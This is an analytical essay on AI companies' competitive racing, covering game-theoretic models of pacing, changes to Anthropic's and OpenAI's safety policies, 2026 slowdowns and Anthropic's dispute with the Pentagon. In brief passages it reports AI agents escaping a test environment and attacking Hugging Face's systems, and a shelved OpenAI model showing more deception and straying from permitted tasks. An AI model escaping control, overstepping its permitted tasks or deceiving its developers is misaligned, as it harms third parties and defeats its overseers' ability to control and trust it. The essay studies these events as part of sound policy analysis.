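One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows what the leader risks by slowing down. The values of α, β, g and r are the same as above, but the hazard rises with distance from safety and is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. One firm is level with safety and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, slowing down is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's current profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader would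 race. If the leader could rely on the follower to keep to the speed of safety after catching up, slowing down would be worth about 0.37 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, and the leader would choose it.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they start. If they are far ahead, a pause means a long wait without growth while the danger continues. In the constant-hazard example, two level firms that follow the pacing plan will pause at a hazard of 0.75 only if they are less than about 0.04 units above safety. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.09. Beyond these limits they race, even though the table lists "pacing only". In the model, companies have the strongest reason to hold back before safety falls behind, which is bad news for anyone who hopes they will slow down once they see that it has.

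### Safety work, patience and threats

Faster safety work helps because firms lose less growth by keeping to its speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4, where only racing could last before, and becomes the only lasting outcome at a hazard of 0.75. But faster safety work may not end racing if the hazard grows in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of the safety level. Racing firms then pull ahead of a fast-moving safety level so slowly that little danger builds up, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

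Patience helps only if the hazard rises as the race goes on, because a patient firm cares more than an impatient one about the later, more dangerous part of the race. If the hazard is constant, the later part is no more dangerous than the earlier part, and both cutoffs stay the same whatever r is.

Firms can also base their plans on past behavior. Each could pace for as long as both have paced, and race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing if every firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent mutual racing and the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm might prefer to slow down rather than carry out the threat. When the threat works, it does so because mutual racing is also bad for the firm that makes it.

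Two firms could also agree to something unsafe. If they are patient enough that r + λ is less than α, and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, they can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One firm advances ahead of safety while the other waits, and then they swap. Both firms gain, but the public bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### What hidden progress does

So far, each firm could always see its rival's current capability. But AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, before a new model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm can then race in secret for a time L while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival reacts, the racing firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps in the race that follows.

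In the example with a constant hazard of 0.75, breaking away is worth 0.364 if the rival reacts at once and 0.444 if it never reacts. If the rival reacts after a lag L, breaking away is worth 0.444 − 0.081e^(−2.25L). Pacing is worth 0.400, so the rivals keep pacing only if they see each other's advances within about 0.27 units of time. This limit depends heavily on the hazard, as these further illustrative figures show.

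| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The firms' patience affects the limit even though the hazard is constant. If r falls from 3 to 2, the limit at a hazard of 0.75 rises from 0.27 to 0.43, because more patient firms care more about the race that would follow a breach.

These figures are hard to convert into months. In 0.27 units of time, a racing firm would raise its profit by about 70 percent if its rival stood still. For a company whose profit doubles every year at full speed, that increase would take about nine months. But r = 3 would then mean that the company values a dollar of next year's profit at only about 35 cents. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size: anything that lets rivals see unreleased work sooner, such as outside evaluators who work inside the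 companies, makes pacing easier to sustain.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major AI laboratory losing control of its own model in a structured evaluation. If secret work is itself dangerous, a firm has less to gain from cheating than the formula implies, but the public may be at risk before any rival knows a race has started.

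### When a firm can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher version in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both eventually stop, but competition can make them go further before they do. In one example, the two split a market according to their capabilities. With values taken from the paper's charts, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a capability of about 1.9, while two competing firms could go as far as 3.5. If relative capability had no effect on how they split the market, they would stop at 1.0.

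If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other keeps raising the risk, and both may race until disaster strikes. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two sensible firms will almost certainly stop.

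When two firms trust each other moderately, a small increase in transparency can make a joint slowdown harder. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly. In the model where firms can speed up again, faster detection never makes a joint slowdown harder, so the value of partial transparency depends on whether a slowdown can be reversed.

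### More firms and larger prizes

There are more than two AI companies, and they are not equal. Fudenberg and Koh's result on threats allows firms to have different profits, but it requires each firm to prefer pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.75 and one firm gains more from its own progress, with an α of 2.6 instead of 2. The hazard is then below that firm's lower cutoff of 0.8, so it would rather race, and permanent pacing fails even though the other firm would be content with it.

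Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, allow for more firms. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below that market size it can also lower the risk.

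Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company slowing down alone. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. In their account, a slower rival relieves the pressure on everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a company that slows down against a rival determined to race only gives away the lead. Which account fits better depends on whether real companies race mainly because they feel chased or because they gain so much from their own progress.

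Neither firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model ever wins the race. Profits rise and fall smoothly with capability, so a firm that has been overtaken can still catch up, and a threat to resume racing remains credible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes instead that a firm can win. If both firms' AGI would be equally safe, the damage from a disaster doesn't affect whether a firm wants to deploy first, because both firms suffer it whoever does. A firm then wants to be first whenever the prize is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], where I is the cost of investment, π the chance that the AGI is safe and S the second firm's share of the prize.

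The cancellation depends on a firm believing that if it waits, its rival will deploy at once and just as dangerously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow the frontier by waiting if its rival responds. When the firm is right about its rival, sharing the prize is more useful than warnings. With I = 2 and π = 0.9, a firm wants to be first for any prize above 2.2 if the loser gets nothing, but only for a prize above 11.1 if the loser gets 40 percent.

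### What profit leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and they point out that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they cared about any of the wider harm. That harm could be very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's economic output per head. Firms that weigh only their own profits may therefore race at a level of risk that the public would pay a great deal to avoid.

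Many harms would not end both firms' profits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. In the model, such harm does little to discourage racing because the firms could cause it and still make a profit.

Company leaders may also want something other than money. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. This makes the pacing plan harder to accept, because the leading company has to let a rival it distrusts catch up. Concern for the public could then work against restraint, much as it does for a state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

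The model also leaves out investors. In it, development costs nothing, and a firm that pauses keeps collecting its profits. A company that depends on outside funding may not be able to wait so easily, and Holland & Knight lists duties to shareholders among the legal risks of an agreement to slow down. Antitrust law is another risk, because a court could see such an agreement as competitors restricting output. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need no contract, but they could still face this risk, because between the cutoffs they have to settle on pacing rather than racing, and the obvious way to do that is to talk.

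### When one firm fears disaster less

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard. The following illustrative figures extend the constant-hazard example to a case where each firm acts on its own estimate of the hazard and knows the other firm's estimate.

If company A estimates the hazard at 0.9 and company B estimates it at 0.6, pacing can still last, since both estimates are above the lower cutoff of 0.5. But B is more tempted to cheat. A would keep pacing even if B took 0.61 units of time to notice a breach, but B would keep pacing only if A would notice one within 0.09 units. Inspectors would therefore do more good at B than at A.

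If B estimates the hazard at only 0.4, permanent pacing fails whatever A believes. B expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it will race. A will then race too, even if it thinks the hazard is 1.2 or far higher. Once the two are level and B is racing, B's progress sets the risk, and slowing down would reduce A's profit without making anyone safer. If A starts ahead, it can hold the frontier at the safety level until B catches up. This differs from the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a sufficiently worried state would pause alone because it might still win, and its own AI would then be safe.

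B does not have to become as worried as A, though. It would prefer joint pacing to a joint race if its estimate rose to just above 0.5. It would also prefer joint pacing at its original estimate of 0.4 if safety advanced at slightly more than 0.6 instead of 0.5, because it would then give up less growth by pacing.

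## How AI companies' promises to hold back came to depend on their rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms decide how fast to go by watching each other. AI companies have written some of their own rules for this into safety policies, which describe the dangers that would make them slow down. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and over that time it replaced a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did with several promises that depend on what rivals do.

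### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

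Each level came with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that no model could reach that level undetected between tests. If one did, the company would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

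Anthropic also addressed rivals in a footnote. It might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it would not count information that had become easier to find through other companies' AI models, because that could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's reckless development of AI made global catastrophe imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could.

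Anthropic was promising to hold back even if everyone else raced, accepting what the payoff tables call the "sucker" payoff. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. However, the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the company's mission.

### The first clause about competitors

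Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of the policy, released in October 2024. By version 2.2, in May 2025, it had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

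This is close to the excuse that Anthropic had refused to allow itself in 2023. As Williams and Freund point out, it also made every safeguard in the policy conditional in principle. Many readers still believed that the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

The policy still affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company switched on its level 3 safeguards, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included software that screens questions and answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic later called the cost of these safeguards reasonable, so the episode does not show whether the company would have accepted a long pause.

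### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained a general promise to pause when safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*.

One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. This evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

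Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards.

Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and thought meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

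None of these reasons would justify going ahead if Anthropic had no competitors, because a company that cannot build a safeguard, or cannot tell whether it needs one, could simply wait. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

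Fudenberg and Koh's model gives that argument some support, but only because it assumes that all the risk comes from the most advanced firm. If each company's AI models add a danger of their own, for instance because criminals could steal them, a pause by one company removes some of the danger even while its rivals race. A careful company would still have to weigh that benefit against the influence it expected to lose by pausing.

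Anthropic was preparing for a rival to race ahead without safeguards, but added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had therefore not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind such a rival.

The timing suggests another pressure, because Anthropic rewrote its promises just as they were about to become more demanding. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply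 avoiding the work.

### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards it already had. Tougher measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did less, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

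An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when the company would raise its commitments. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines these as models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by AI itself. The appendix covers the first three situations in this table but not the last.

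| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
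| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

People worry most about a close race with a careless competitor, and Anthropic has promised least for that case. After readers queried the wording, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

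Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead fits the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, where a state with a comfortable lead can often pause alone. But a pause under this promise would last no longer than the lead. Unlike the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, Anthropic promises to keep to the speed of safety after a rival catches up only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful.

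Such evidence could be hard to get, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. If five competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is only 33 percent. Anthropic may also be unable to tell whether the condition holds, because rivals' newest models are often unreleased.

Anthropic's policy used to require more caution when the company was in doubt. Under version 2.2, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure whether its competitors are being careful.

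If every company made the same matching promise, they would be in something like the trust dilemma. They could all keep their promises either by being careful together or by carrying on together with weak safeguards. To get from weak safeguards to careful ones, one company would have to go first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in safety demonstrations that others can check, which could start that process, but it has not promised to wait for competitors to follow.

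### OpenAI's version

OpenAI wrote its own clause about rivals into its main safety policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, it might adjust its own requirements. Before it did, it would:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the outside world had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
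- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier refused to release any model above "medium risk". Under its new framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

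OpenAI's trigger was easier for outsiders to check than the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because a rival's release is public. Anthropic could act if it believed a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival, and Anthropic's clause had no such limit.

Both companies nevertheless relied on the idea that they might add little to the danger once a rival had gone ahead. Even if each company is right about this, the combined contribution of several companies can be large. Suppose one company's release creates a 4 percent chance of severe harm, and four more companies follow, each adding one percentage point. Together, the four followers would double the risk to 8 percent.

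Companies also copy each other's caution. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". But Williams and Freund worry that other companies could cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new risk reports.

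OpenAI has since had to rethink its approach because one of its own systems, rather than a rival's release, exposed a weakness in it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. After its research model attacked Hugging Face in July, the company overhauled its safety controls. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

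### A threshold without a pause

Anthropic's new promises faced an important test in November 2026. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. The threshold uses the same criterion as the definition of a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic can declare it met if it expects the pace of progress to double, even if it hasn't yet observed a doubling. A doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if ordinary progress multiplied effective compute by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

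On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold (Zinner and Beacon Bot, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had reached the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

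METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had already read the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and systematically examine its models' behaviour. It plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to publish risk reports and have outsiders review them, but it does not plan to pause. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. They would require a developer to argue convincingly that even state-backed thieves, or the developer's own chief executive, could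 not use its systems to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's 2023 policy would probably have led to a different result. The company guessed then that a model able to give AI research a massive boost would belong at level 4. It promised not to continue training at a new level until it had defined that level and built safeguards to contain such a model. The safeguards it sketched for level 4 included security that would make theft prohibitively expensive even for a state. If Anthropic had kept this policy and could not yet meet that standard, it would have had to stop training.

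Competition has weakened Anthropic's promise to delay, which now depends partly on other companies. If a highly capable model is close, as Anthropic's decision implies, the appendix on competitors would require a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that every close rival was careful. Outsiders cannot judge whether these conditions are met, because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, saying they could help other developers speed up.

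### Slowdowns in 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026 despite these pressures. OpenAI stopped what eWeek calls its largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and did not say when it would resume. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

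Google went ahead and released new Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and in late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, first. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place, and in the same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second.

OpenAI gave up one release and stayed among the leading companies, which suggests that a leader can reject an unsafe model without falling behind, at least when the delay lasts weeks. But shelving a release does not stop the research behind it, and GPT-6.2 came out soon afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, OpenAI gave up some immediate profit while its capability may have kept growing. Halting the training run restrained the company more directly, but rivals cannot easily see such a halt or know when it ends.

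Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Both steps slow development itself, so they come closer to pacing than OpenAI's decision not to release a model.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept a much longer wait if other companies had to accept it too. He had called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The comparison is rough because the proposed law would apply only to large advances, but it gives some idea of how much more restraint a company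 will accept when its rivals must follow the same rule.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a similar point in July when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, and did not ask their own employers to stop alone.

### Investors and the stock market

A stock market listing adds investors, who have their own priorities. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its plans to sell shares (Anthropic, 2026), a little over three months after it dropped the general promise to pause. A company seeking investors has a reason to avoid a promise that could require it to stop developing its main product for an unknown length of time.

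No published evidence shows that investors asked for the change. Anthropic did not mention them in its announcement, and the timing alone is weak evidence because the company had other reasons to act in February. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI. Directors can use that duty to defend a costly delay, but they must still decide how much delay the mission requires.

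The listing also made Anthropic more open in one respect. The company warned in its first public prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened. Zinner and Beacon Bot found no separate announcement of the November decision on the research threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors may dislike a pause, but a company that wants their money has to disclose its risks, and competitors and the public can read those disclosures too.

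### Did rivalry force the changes or excuse them?

On one reading, competition left Anthropic little choice. A company that paused alone for a year might lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how others build AI. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They later became more positive, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause and thought that keeping the promise on paper would tempt it to use its escape clause and play down the danger its models added. An honest retreat with more reporting on the risks seemed better to them.

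The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. If crossing a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model has not quite crossed it. Anthropic was ready to declare the research threshold met in November, which gives this argument some support. But the declaration was much easier to make under the new policy, because it no longer committed Anthropic to stop.

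On the other reading, Anthropic used its rivals as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke important promises that people had relied on. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep them, but thinks the change made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other later.

Several facts fit this second reading better. Anthropic acted before any competitor had put it in the position it described, and it already had a clause that would have let it respond if one did. Competition also cannot explain why it left out promises that would hardly have slowed it down. Williams and Freund suggest two such promises, a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also thought in March that Anthropic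 was pushing for regulation less energetically than it should have, given its own argument.

Anthropic has since answered some of these criticisms. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it met a published safety goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. In November, Amodei also proposed much stronger regulation than the company had sought in March. Anthropic would have to give something up under his proposals, though the model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that a rule that slows everyone can also suit a company in the lead.

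Rivalry seems to best explain why Anthropic would no longer promise an open-ended pause, but it poorly explains the lack of smaller promises. The slowdowns of 2026 suggest that competition leaves some room for restraint, since Anthropic slowed down for six weeks and OpenAI gave up a release, each without a binding agreement. But no leading AI company has stopped for long enough to lose its position, so version 3.0's central claim, that a long pause would put less careful companies in charge, remains a prediction.

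A conditional promise could in principle restrain rivals better than the unconditional one it replaced. Competitors have a reason to be careful if Anthropic will match their caution, whereas they could race ahead and benefit if Anthropic would pause whatever they did. But competitors must be able to prove their caution, and they must trust Anthropic to keep its promise, which became harder after it changed its policy in February.

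## How governments and companies narrow each other's choices

A company deciding whether to hold back has to consider its government as well as its rivals. Governments want economic growth, tax revenue and military strength, and they rely on private companies for much of the AI that could provide them. Companies want contracts, permits for data centres, access to foreign markets and light regulation. Because each side can withhold what the other wants, a company may drop a safeguard to keep a government contract, and a government may drop a rule if it fears losing an industry.

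In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) modelled this relationship for technologies that have many uses and could greatly affect both wealth and national security. The model has three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each with its own goals, resources and constraints. Leung tested it on the histories of American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, dividing each into the same phases, before applying it to AI.

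| Technology | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not yet begun in 2019 |

The model fitted much of this history. The state depended on firms for the best commercial technology, and both invested in research and in a healthy market. As the technology matured, the state tried to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people and products to foreign adversaries. For example, the US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. It loosened those rules between 1996 and 2000, after software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

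Leung predicted that AI firms would face more legal limits and more pressure to serve national defence, that export controls would grow, and that researchers would lose political influence. The first three predictions have held up well. But all three historical cases are American, so they offer less evidence about a country like China, where the state controls companies more directly.

Government rewards and penalties can turn one of the games described earlier into another. In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor gains 1 by racing instead of holding back, whatever the other does, so a penalty of 1.5 for racing would make holding back the better choice. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint yields 5 for each actor, racing alone 4 and mutual racing 2. If a government pays a bonus of 1.5 to any company that races, racing alone yields 5.5 and mutual racing 3.5. Each company then does better by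 racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 3.5 instead of 5.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits were only written terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

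That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

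Hegseth had a point, since officers cannot easily plan around a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception, an arrangement that would be unlikely to reassure a commander. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, so the department could have solved the problem by ending the contract.

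Instead, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the department might force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The department was thus treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

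Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. The department gave itself up to six months to switch. Losing the original agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that the wider measures could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

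### What the rival suppliers did

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the company agreed to let the department use its AI for "all lawful purposes", and the contract bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control.

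OpenAI relied more on technical barriers. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software on them, and keep staff with security clearances involved. The contract also refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when the parties signed, so OpenAI believes later changes in the law would not loosen its limits.

OpenAI considered this better protection than Anthropic's original contract, and in one way it probably was, because Anthropic could not detect forbidden uses. But OpenAI's limits depended heavily on existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate for limiting surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI and the department narrowed the gap by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

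OpenAI also asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. But OpenAI's agreement with the department still weakened Anthropic's position, because the department now had another source of advanced AI.

By 1 May the department had cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Claude had at first been the only AI model on those networks, and Michael explained in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". According to the Miami Herald, the department said the first seven companies it announced had accepted "any lawful use".

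A buyer that needs only one willing supplier gains a great deal from having more to choose from. If each supplier independently has a 30 percent chance of accepting the buyer's terms, a buyer with eight suppliers has a 94 percent chance that at least one will accept. Real suppliers' decisions are not independent, because a company that expects its rivals to accept has less reason to refuse. If it refuses, it will lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to.

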